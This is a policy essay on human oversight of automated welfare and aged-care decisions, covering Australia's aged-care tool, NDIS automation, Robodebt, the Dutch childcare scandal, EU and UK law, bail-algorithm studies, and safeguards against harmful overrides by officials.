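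The 834 requests for internal review don't show how often the aged care assessment tool errs, and neither do the 150 or more incorrect outcomes that Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has collected, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, did not measure the error rate either, but his report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

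The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but Anderson replied that they had involved an earlier version and earlier legislation. In one complaint he received, a family said their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months (Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*). Anderson said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" (Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*).

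Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. When he reported in October, the law still gave assessors no override. The Senate had passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore it, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. The bill would let assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. It would also require notices to explain how the agency used the tool, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026).

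The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called those claims unsubstantiated. If raising one person by a level costs A$10,000 a year, A$6 billion would pay for 600,000 increases for a year. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* puts the number of people with ongoing packages in June 2026 at only about 390,000. Spread over four years, the money would still raise about 150,000 people by a level. A cost that high would imply either that overrides were granted very loosely or that the tool underestimates needs on a huge scale. Rae's concern about waiting times is more plausible, because more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of care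 and an override that can only increase funding would add to the demand.

Rae, the minister, instead proposed that delegates refer difficult cases to the department's Secretary, who could use discretion. This would move the decision from the person who has seen the claimant's home to the department's most senior official, or more likely to that official's staff. It could work for rare conditions, but it would be slow if the tool often went wrong. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

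The department could find out which plan is better without waiting for a new law. It could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding, and send a random sample of cases, including some where the assessor and the tool agreed, to independent clinicians. Within a few months it would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for its own staff.

### When human involvement counts in law

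Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. To prevent agencies from avoiding the rule by having someone press "approve", 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The aged-care delegates would not meet this standard because they lacked that authority, nor would an official who signed thousands of garnishee orders a day, because she could not consider the data.

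In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a credit agency had calculated scores for lenders, who made the final decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a fraud score that a benefits agency's investigators almost always act on, although a score that only starts an inquiry may not affect people significantly enough to count as one.

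In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers may make regulations on what counts. The Act also permits more automation, provided that people can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, which include many decisions about disability benefits. For other decisions, a human may become involved only if the claimant requests it, which vulnerable people are the least likely to do.

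Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not a person makes the final decision. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must have nearly the same abilities that Australia's federal guidance lists for operators, and must also be able to stop the system. These abilities closely match the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues describe. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

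### Can software exercise discretion?

All these tests assume that a person could have made the decision differently. In Australia, the dispute over the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, is about letting software make judgements. A bill introduced in 2026 proposed letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, iTnews reported in July. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026).

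The phrase "state of mind" has a legal background. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. Legislation can avoid that result by giving a computer's output the legal force of an official's judgement, but this does not make an official think about the case.

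Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, with too few safeguards against unlawful decisions. He also said automated NDIS decisions would become harder to review. *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target* (Weisenberger, 2026) argued that taking people out of the process would damage lives. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), on the bill's passage, describes denials about automation.

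Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* reports that the agency running the scheme promised in December 2025 that "real people who are trained NDIS staff" would always approve plans. It adds that, in the same month, The Guardian reported an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff could not amend them. Both accounts could be true, but the promise would mean very little if staff had to approve plans they had no power to change.

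Human planners differ in their decisions, whereas software would treat identical records identically. Katherine McAlister, the mother in the Dubbo article, also complains about past decisions by staff with no medical training. But her son has a rare, fatal disease, and consistency doesn't help him if the records leave out what makes his case unusual. One compromise is to let software approve the support a person requests but leave every refusal or reduction to an official who can overrule the software. A disabled person could then not lose care without a human decision, though the agency would still need to audit the approvals.

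### Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as reading a claimant's letter, updating an address and stopping a payment. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026) advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly if it is high-stakes or irreversible.

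Where the agency places those checkpoints matters because an agent can produce more requests than anyone can read. If it takes 20 actions on each of 40 cases in a working day, an official who must approve every action has 800 approvals to make, with about 34 seconds for each. She would do better to approve only the few actions that can hurt someone, such as a change of bank details, a cancellation or a demand for repayment. The agency should then deny the agent the access it would need to take those actions without her approval.

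## How can human intervention do harm, and what prevents it?

Officials who are allowed to correct an agency's software can also do harm. They might make honest mistakes, act out of prejudice or revenge, give in to pressure to save money, tamper with settings, or make a well-meant phone call that goes wrong. These problems need separate safeguards, because a rule that stops a vindictive official will do little to prevent mistakes by an untrained one.

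| Harmful intervention | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced or inconsistent overrides | An officer restores payments mostly to people who remind her of her own family | Written reasons, and an audit of overrides by group |
| Pressure to meet savings targets | A team must recover a set number of debts each month, whatever the files contain | No recovery quotas |
| Improper changes to rules or thresholds | A manager lowers a fraud tool's cut-off to keep investigators busy | A log of every change, and separate roles |
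| Retaliation against complainants | A minister's office gives a critic's details to a journalist | Protected complaints |
| Untrained contact with someone in crisis | An officer argues with a suicidal caller about her debt | Immediate transfer to trained staff |

### Prejudice in accepting and rejecting advice

Officials can discriminate by accepting software's advice more readily about some people than about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. In one of their Dutch experiments, 904 people saw predictions of how well teachers would perform. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether an algorithm or a human expert had made the prediction.

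A further experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had just broken. The effect may also be weaker among professionals, or the earlier result could have been partly due to chance.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more by choosing those who had done well. Some participants had no software, while others saw grades from either a "fair"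 program that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

Without software, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared among those who used the fair program, and those who used the generic one favoured men. The generic program also biased choices against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, and their own preferences about gender and nationality had about the same influence on their choices with or without software.

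They also often ignored good advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following the grades throughout would have earned most of them more. An agency that removes bias from its software therefore still has to deal with bias in the people who use it. It is unclear how strong that bias is among benefits staff, because the participants were bankers and recruiters playing for about €5.

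### What judges do with risk scores

The evidence on overrides is better for courts than for benefits offices, because some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and record what defendants did next. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm advised judges on releasing defendants before trial. Judges who release more defendants usually see more of them miss court or face arrest again, so the researchers compared each judge with an estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants.

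The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining tenth beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues reported the same proportions in the later version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

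The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an agency can't find its worst overriders by counting overrides. The judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

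Software can also influence officials by protecting them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright suggests this may be because judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. A benefits officer who restores a payment despite a fraud flag does not have that protection.

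In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient default for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants. Defendants can therefore have unequal access to leniency even when the recommendations are the same.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports a different kind of override in Virginia, where judges gave young offenders shorter sentences than their risk scores suggested, although young people are more likely to reoffend. These overrides were mistaken as predictions but may have been right as sentencing decisions, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

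The main reason not to apply the bail figures directly to welfare is that the two kinds of decision are judged by different standards. Angelova and colleagues could score the judges because the law gives bail decisions a narrow aim, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. An officer deciding a pension claim has to apply the law to the facts, and her override is correct if the law requires it, whatever the claimant does next. The software's accuracy, and the information officials have that it lacks, will also differ between a court and a benefits office.

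The method is easier to transfer than the numbers. An agency can learn whose overrides improve decisions by randomly assigning comparable files to officers and having independent reviewers decide a sample of the files again.

### Written reasons and audits by group

Officers who override the software should record which fact it lacked or got wrong and where they learned it. For example, a colleague can check "Claimant was in hospital from 3 to 19 May, discharge letter on file" but not "Claimant not credible". One or two sentences are enough, since a long form would discourage overrides. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recommend that organisations let users justify overrides and give them data on their own performance and biases. The professionals they interviewed also wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

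A prejudiced officer can still write a plausible reason every time, so the agency needs to compare overrides between groups. Suppose officers raise support for 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, with 200 similar claimants in each. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 17 percentage points, which is enough to justify an investigation. With only 30 claimants in each group, as one officer might see in a month, the range would be minus 8 to plus 28, so the agency would have to combine data from several months or several officers.

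A gap in override rates between groups doesn't prove prejudice, because one group may have more needs that the software misses. Reviewers should therefore make a fresh decision on some cases from each group without seeing the officer's answer. They should include cases that nobody overrode, because a prejudiced officer's worst decisions may be those where she didn't override the software.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit investigations

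In the Netherlands, biased software and biased officials reinforced each other. From 2013, the tax office used a program that learned from past applications for childcare allowance to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that they received no explanation of why a score was high.

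Officials also selected people without the program's help. They used nationality in fraud investigations and stopped payments to families who used a suspect childminding agency without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The Dutch National Ombudsman's 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), examined the treatment of 232 such families.

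The tax office then demanded huge repayments for small faults. A missing document or an unpaid part of the childcare fee could cost a family the whole year's allowance, because officials read the law as all or nothing. The highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused a normal repayment plan. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

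Human involvement in individual cases did not protect these parents. Written reasons might have helped some of them, because a reason such as "her childminding agency is under investigation" is not evidence about the mother. A second signature would probably have helped less, because a colleague working under the same instructions would often have agreed. An outside audit comparing decisions by nationality looks like the strongest safeguard, because it could have exposed the pattern even if every official thought the approach was fair.

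### Savings targets

Amnesty International also describes a financial incentive behind the Dutch investigations, because the tax office had to show that its fraud work recovered enough money to pay for itself. Officials may give in to such pressure without disliking claimants. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

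If managers tell a team to recover 200 debts a month but its files contain only 120 genuine ones, the team can meet the target only by raising 80 debts against people who owe nothing. An honest team will miss the target and seem lazy compared with a dishonest one.

No officer or team should have a quota for recoveries, cancellations or fraud findings. A finance ministry still has to forecast savings, but the forecast does little harm unless managers divide it into monthly targets or an executive's bonus depends on it. Managers may object that staff without targets will miss real debts. The agency can address this by scoring a random sample of each team's decisions and counting both missed debts and false ones as errors.

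### Who may change a threshold?

An officer who cuts payments improperly has to do it one file at a time, but someone who can change an automated system's settings can affect thousands of people in an afternoon. Suppose a fraud tool screens 500,000 claimants and a manager lowers the cut-off so that it flags 3 per cent of them instead of 2. That adds 5,000 investigations, which an officer opening 30 files a day would need about 167 working days to start. HMRC's decision to drop the payroll check from its child benefit enquiries was a change of this sort.

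Every change to a rule, threshold or data source should go into a log that records:

- the old and new settings
- who asked for the change, who approved it and why
- how many people it should affect, and in which groups
- the result of a test on past cases
- how to reverse it.

The people who make the changes must not be able to edit the log. The NSW Government's 2022 framework lists two related risks: a system may have little or no record of its decision history, and outsiders may be unable to audit its decisions accurately. A log reduces both risks if someone outside the project reads it.

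Separate roles, like those of the four responsible officers in New South Wales, can stop a bad change before it is made, while a log only helps people find it afterwards. If the officer responsible for outcomes wants to lower the threshold because recoveries are down, the technical officer can test how many innocent people it would flag, the data officer can check that the records are good enough, and the officer responsible for use can judge whether staff could handle the extra cases. Any of them should be able to block the change.

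The framework's rule that the four roles "must not be held by the same person" could mean that nobody may hold all four or that nobody may hold any two. Under the looser reading, one manager could be responsible for both the savings and the technical tests, and approve her own threshold. The Digital Transformation Agency is even less strict, noting that its advice on spreading roles creates no new requirements. A small agency may not have four suitable officials, but it can at least have different people propose and test each change.

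### Punishing people who complain

The Robodebt scheme produced a clear case of retaliation. In early 2017, people who had received wrong debts were speaking to journalists. Rachelle Miller, media adviser to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, later told the Royal Commission that Tudge had asked for the file of every person who complained in the media. His office gave some of their details to a newspaper it considered friendly, which used them in a story that made the complaints look unfounded.

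In February 2017 the writer Andie Fox published an article about Centrelink pursuing her for a debt. The office of the minister, Alan Tudge, and the Department of Human Services then gave a journalist information about her claims and her relationship with a former partner, which the journalist published. The Royal Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients to distract from and discourage criticism of the scheme.

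Australia's privacy regulator concluded in 2018 that the department's disclosure about Fox did not break the law. Privacy law can allow an agency to use personal information to answer public criticism, so an agency that wants people to complain should adopt a stricter rule and release nothing from a complainant's file without her written consent. It can still correct a false story by publishing general facts, such as how it calculates debts, or by asking the person for permission to reply. This will sometimes leave an unfair accusation unanswered, but that does less harm to a government department than losing her privacy does to a claimant.

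Most retaliation would be less obvious than this. An annoyed official could open a new investigation, ask for five years of bank statements or put the person's case last in the queue. The agency should therefore keep complaints separate from benefit files and log everyone who opens them, including ministers' staff. For perhaps six months after a complaint, only an officer with no connection to it should be able to start an investigation or reduce the person's support. The agency can also check whether complainants face more investigations than similar people who did not complain. Employees who report faults need their own protected channel, although they usually don't depend on the agency for food, as complainants may.

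### When the wrong person tries to help

A well-meaning officer can harm someone in crisis. She might tell a suicidal caller that other people have bigger debts, promise that the agency will cancel his debt when it may not, or transfer him to a queue where he waits for forty minutes and hangs up. If four departments ring him the next day, he has to explain to each of them why he wanted to die.

Untrained staff often avoid the subject of suicide for fear of making things worse. *Does Asking about Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. The studies did not involve officials who were also demanding money, so they don't show that every conversation with a benefits agency is safe.

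The untrained officer's job should be small and clear. She asks whether the caller is safe, pauses the agency's action against him, and stays on the line until a trained colleague joins the call. If he is in immediate danger, she calls the emergency services and, where she safely can, tells him so. She doesn't discuss the debt, assess whether he is telling the truth, or try to counsel him. One named person handles later contact.

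### One officer to help, two to harm

Several of these safeguards could be based on a single rule, that one officer may change an outcome in a person's favour but two must agree to worsen it. The reason is that a wrongful cut can leave someone without food, while a wrongful payment usually costs the agency money it can afford to lose.

The rule works only if the agency defines "worsen" carefully. Suppose a woman receives A$800 a fortnight, the software recommends A$500 and an officer clicks "accept". A rule that covered only overrides would let that officer alone cut her income by A$300 a fortnight, because accepting the recommendation isn't an override. The agency should instead compare each decision with the support the person already receives. For a new applicant, it has to use the software's recommendation as the baseline. New conditions, demands for documents and long delays should also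 count as making things worse.

Some decisions help one person at another's expense. If separated parents both claim the benefit for a child, moving it from the father to the mother harms him, so two officers should decide.

Suppose two 80-year-old women, Ruth and Elena, each live alone after a hip fracture. The software recommends ten hours of home care a week for each. Ruth's officer notices the stairs to her bathroom and adds four hours. Elena has similar stairs to her bathroom, but her officer rarely changes a recommendation and leaves hers at ten hours.

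Suppose each officer sees 100 claimants like them, and that second opinions come equally often from lenient and strict colleagues, who decide independently:

| Changes per 100 similar claimants | Lenient officer | Strict officer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support raised by one officer | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Support cut, if one officer could do it | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Support cut, if two must agree | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

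In principle, the rule removes most of the risk that someone loses support because they happened to get a strict officer. It would remove less in practice, because colleagues share habits and a junior officer may not want to contradict a senior one. The second officer should therefore come from another team and record an answer before seeing the first officer's.

The rule doesn't reduce the gap of 25 between the officers in how many people get extra hours. Elena gets no less than the software recommended, so her case doesn't trigger a second opinion, and she has never heard of Ruth, so she has no reason to complain. If hours are limited, the difference also leaves less for other people. At four hours each, the lenient officer gives out 120 extra hours a week and the strict one 20. The 100-hour difference would give ten people on the waiting list a full ten hours each.

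Taking Ruth's hours away to fix this would be wrong if she needs them. The agency should use her officer's written reason to look for other claimants who have stairs, starting with those whose officers seldom change anything. Otherwise the rule would protect individuals from harsh officials but let officials be generous mainly to people they like.

Letting one officer raise payments also makes it easy to favour relatives and friends. The software can block officers from opening the files of people they have declared as relatives, close friends or former partners, and compare addresses and bank accounts to find undeclared connections. These checks protect claimants as well as public money, because a violent former partner who works for the agency could otherwise look up where a woman now lives. A second officer should also check large increases after payment starts, so that the check doesn't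 delay help.

### How much discretion should officials have?

The bail study gives the best argument for restricting discretion. If most officials' overrides are no better than random, claimants would be better off with a consistent rule. A court or an advocate can also examine a written rule more easily than an officer's instinct. But Angelova and colleagues found no single policy that suits every judge, because strict limits would also stop the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

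In the Dutch case, officials who believed that the law required full repayment had no discretion to treat a missing document as a small mistake. Applying that rule more consistently would have harmed more families. Rule-writers also cannot foresee every situation, such as a flood that leaves thousands of people with no documents, no fixed address and a one-off relief payment that looks like income.

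An officer should have less discretion to reduce support than to increase it. She should need a second officer and a specific legal ground to reduce someone's support, but to increase it she should only need to record a fact that the software lacked. If an audit finds that an officer's overrides are poor, the agency can send the cases she wants to change to a better reviewer. Only taking away her power to override would leave her claimants with whatever the software decided.

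Officers' reasons for adding hours can also improve the rules. If 20 officers cite stairs, the agency should test whether stairs reliably increase the need for care and, if they do, add a question about stairs to the assessment. Elena would then get the extra hours whichever officer handled her case.

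## Who can hold an agency to these requirements?

An agency that adopts a two-officer rule or bans recovery quotas can usually drop the safeguard without outside approval, as HMRC dropped its payroll check. These safeguards last only if someone outside the agency can find out when the agency drops them and make it restore them.

### Answering questions and being answerable

An agency that answers every question in an ethics assessment can be held to its answers only if a named person signs them, someone independent checks them against the agency's records, and someone can order a change if they are wrong. The people affected also need enough information to challenge a decision.

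When an Australian statute lets a computer make a decision, it usually treats a nominated person as having made it, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises departments that commission bills. The nominee is normally the minister, the head of the agency or the agency itself. A department's Secretary may therefore legally make thousands of decisions a day that she has never seen. This gives a claimant something to appeal against, but it doesn't mean anyone checked the decision.

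Checks on agencies are often weak too. Under the 2022 New South Wales framework, agencies could ignore the outside review body's recommendations. The 2026 framework also sends high-risk uses to independent review, but unless the reviewers can refuse a project or at least publish their objections, the agency still has the final say. Federal agencies report on their AI systems to the Digital Transformation Agency. Chaney (2026), an independent Australian MP, says in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that it is unclear whether anyone at the Digital Transformation Agency ensures that they comply.

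How much an affected person can find out about a program may depend on who owns the software. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Anderson, 2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's submission to the Attorney-General's Department, describes two Australian state cases from 2022. One concerned a program that calculated rent subsidies and the other a behavioural interview program. In both, people could not use freedom-of-information law to find out how the program worked, because a private supplier held the explanation and the agency did not. An agency can prevent this with a contract that gives it a copy of the rules and the right to disclose them.

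Anderson rejects complexity as an excuse for withholding reasons. He suggests giving a short, accurate account of the input data and a simplified account of the rules, which could have been done in two sentences for a robodebt.

### Which systems do the rules cover?

An assessment limited to AI could have missed Robodebt. The main instruments differ on whether they would cover its income averaging:

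| Instrument | Systems it covers | Would it cover income averaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's federal AI policy | AI only | No |
| EU AI Act | AI, but not programs that only follow human-written rules | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI, with a similar exclusion | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement | Yes |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Any technology, if the decision is solely automated | Yes, where no official took part |
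| Australia's privacy rules from December 2026 | Computer programs that make or substantially inform significant decisions | Yes |

The Attorney-General's Department has acknowledged that most automation in the Australian government is relatively simple and follows fixed rules. A policy limited to AI therefore leaves out most of the systems that decide people's payments. Focusing on AI still has some logic, because nobody writes out in advance everything that a machine-learning system will do.

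A rule that covers only "decisions" can also be too narrow. Anderson wants safeguards to cover administrative actions as well, since agencies may misjudge whether an action affects anyone's rights. The first Robodebt letter, for example, only asked for information, so officials could have called it harmless, but failing to reply led to a debt.

Australia's new privacy duties are the broadest of the rules that bind its federal agencies. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make or inform and the personal information those programs use. Even a spreadsheet with formulas may count as such a program, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), and an organisation that fails to comply may face civil penalties. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) confirms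 that the duties apply to government agencies. Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026) explains that, under the privacy regulator's guidance, an effect that would be trivial for most people can be significant for a child, a poor person or someone with a disability.

However, a privacy policy describes decisions only in general terms, so a woman could not learn from it that a program had averaged her wages. Publishing the policy also does not make the averaging lawful.

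Rules that do cover a system may not apply yet or in full. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties for benefits systems, including the duty to suspend a dangerous system, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the US, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice required by M-25-21, though the officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget.

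### Australia's unfinished reform

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation in July 2023. The first (17.1) was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under that framework, people would have a clear route to review, departmental websites would explain each process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second (17.2) was that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions.

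Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Each recommendation asked the government only to "consider" a reform, so it could accept both without committing to a law.

The Attorney-General's Department finished a public consultation in January 2025. Its consultation paper mentioned recommendation 17.2 only in passing, and Anderson objected that the framework should settle external oversight from the start. On 20 July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing that framework. According to the Russian-language article *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), the government had not decided which systems to cover, whether to include contractors, what explanations people would get, how appeals would work or who would enforce the rules. These are most of the points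 that a claimant's protection depends on.

Chaney introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a single standard for the whole federal government. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists its main provisions:

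- a ban on unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, on automating discretionary judgements
- a risk assessment before an agency automates significant administrative action
- notice and a meaningful explanation for each person affected
- a human power to override high-risk systems
- continued rights to a review
- a public register of systems, with review and audit functions for the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

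The bill would regulate automation that other laws allow, but would not authorise any more of it. OPAX records its introduction and second reading on 7 September, and no later stage. It is unlikely to get further, because Labor controls the House of Representatives and is preparing its own bill. The Attorney-General's Department was "continuing to consult widely" in September, a spokesperson said in Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*.

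Chaney's evidence of public support comes from 761 survey responses in her own electorate. Nearly 85 per cent of respondents wanted agencies to tell people about automated decisions, but only about 65 per cent wanted them to publish how each system works. People who answer an MP's survey on automation probably care about it more than most, so the figures are a poor guide to national opinion.

In November 2026 the prime minister announced a separate AI regulator. Infostart's Hungarian report *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) says the new protections should include mandatory reporting of AI risks and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. Neither measure would catch a benefits program that estimates fortnightly income by dividing a year's wages by 26.

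### New Zealand widens automation first

New Zealand chose to allow more automation of benefit decisions. The New Zealand Government (2026) announced on 29 May that the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill had passed its third reading. The Green Party (2026) said the same day that the bill was about to have its first reading. Both can be true if Parliament took the bill through every stage in one day, which it can do under urgency. A select committee would then have had no time to hear from people who live on benefits.

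Social Development Minister Louise Upston said the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, and that automating the many straightforward ones would give case managers more time with clients. She said the ministry would use automation only where a decision required no discretion. The government said the bill also strengthened legal requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight.

The Green Party's spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, objected that the bill allowed automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". He argued that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs to eat this week or notice that a rule doesn't fit the family's situation. He wanted more frontline workers instead.

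The minister was describing how her ministry intended to use the power, while her critic was describing how far it could go. A later minister can change that intention without returning to Parliament, so limiting automation to straightforward decisions protects claimants best if the limit is in the Act. "Straightforward" also needs a definition, because deciding whether someone owes a debt is not a simple calculation like dividing a salary by 26.

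### Do agencies comply?

Agencies can fail to meet even a duty to publish information. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed 23 agencies that have authority to automate decisions under a total of 64 statutes. Reviewers searched the agencies' websites, AI transparency statements and publication plans to see whether an ordinary person could find out if an agency used automation.

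| What the agencies had published | Number of agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that they used automated decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automation, without confirming its use | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |
| Guidelines or a policy on automated decisions | 0 |

The reviewers did not ask the agencies what they used, so the counts measure only what agencies disclosed. Twenty-three agencies had permission to use automation, which the Kyabram Free Press misreported as at least 23 agencies using it. The OAIC thought, based on outside sources, that two of the silent or vague agencies probably did use automation, although its results table shows such evidence for three.

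One regulator stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but it had not disclosed that its portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be accurate and still mislead a reader who wanted to know about any kind of automation.

The agencies had some excuse, because the OAIC had not yet stated in its guidelines that they had to disclose automation. The OAIC has promised to add this. But it withheld the names of the agencies that performed badly, so a claimant can't tell whether her agency is one of them.

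The Freedom of Information Act contains a stronger remedy than a critical review. An agency that fails to publish a rule or practice must not let it disadvantage someone who could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. A Robodebt recipient who confirmed her annual wage might have argued that she would have sent her payslips instead if she had known about the averaging, but she would first have had to learn that the rule existed.

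Canada requires federal departments to publish their impact assessments, but the published collection seems small. By 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University had assembled a register of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, from news reports, parliamentary documents and information requests. The government's collection then held fewer than 20 assessments. The gap is not a count of violations, because the register included older tools and ones outside the Directive. Without a complete list of systems, compliance is hard to audit.

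### Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, auditors and regulators

| Body | Speed | Access to data | Power to halt | Reach to people who never complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Usually months or years; days for an urgent order | What the parties disclose or the court orders | Strong, though an appeal may suspend the order | Good, once somebody sues |
| Tribunal | Weeks to months | Mostly one person's file | Usually limited to one decision | Poor, unless the agency applies the ruling to others |
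| Ombudsman | Months | Wide | Usually none | Good, if it investigates the whole system |
| Auditor | Often about a year | Very wide, including random samples | None | Good |
| Dedicated regulator | Depends on its staff | Depends on its law | Can be strong | Good, if it inspects without waiting for complaints |

Courts can protect people who would never sue. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud. Civil-society groups brought the case, so nobody SyRI had flagged needed to come forward. But by then legislation had authorized the program for more than five years, and few groups can afford such a case.

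Tribunals are cheaper and quicker for one person, but their power depends on what they may change. Under plans described in Chaney's paper, someone could appeal their NDIS support package, but the tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess them and run the software again. If the software's rules are the problem, the second result will be wrong for the same reason. An internal review could take up to 90 days, which is a long time to go without essential care.

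A person who obtains a manual decision may need to appeal against that too. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) asks departments to consider whether an official's decision that replaces the computer's will be open to review. If the computer awards ten hours of home care and an officer reduces them to eight, the claimant should be able to challenge the officer's decision.

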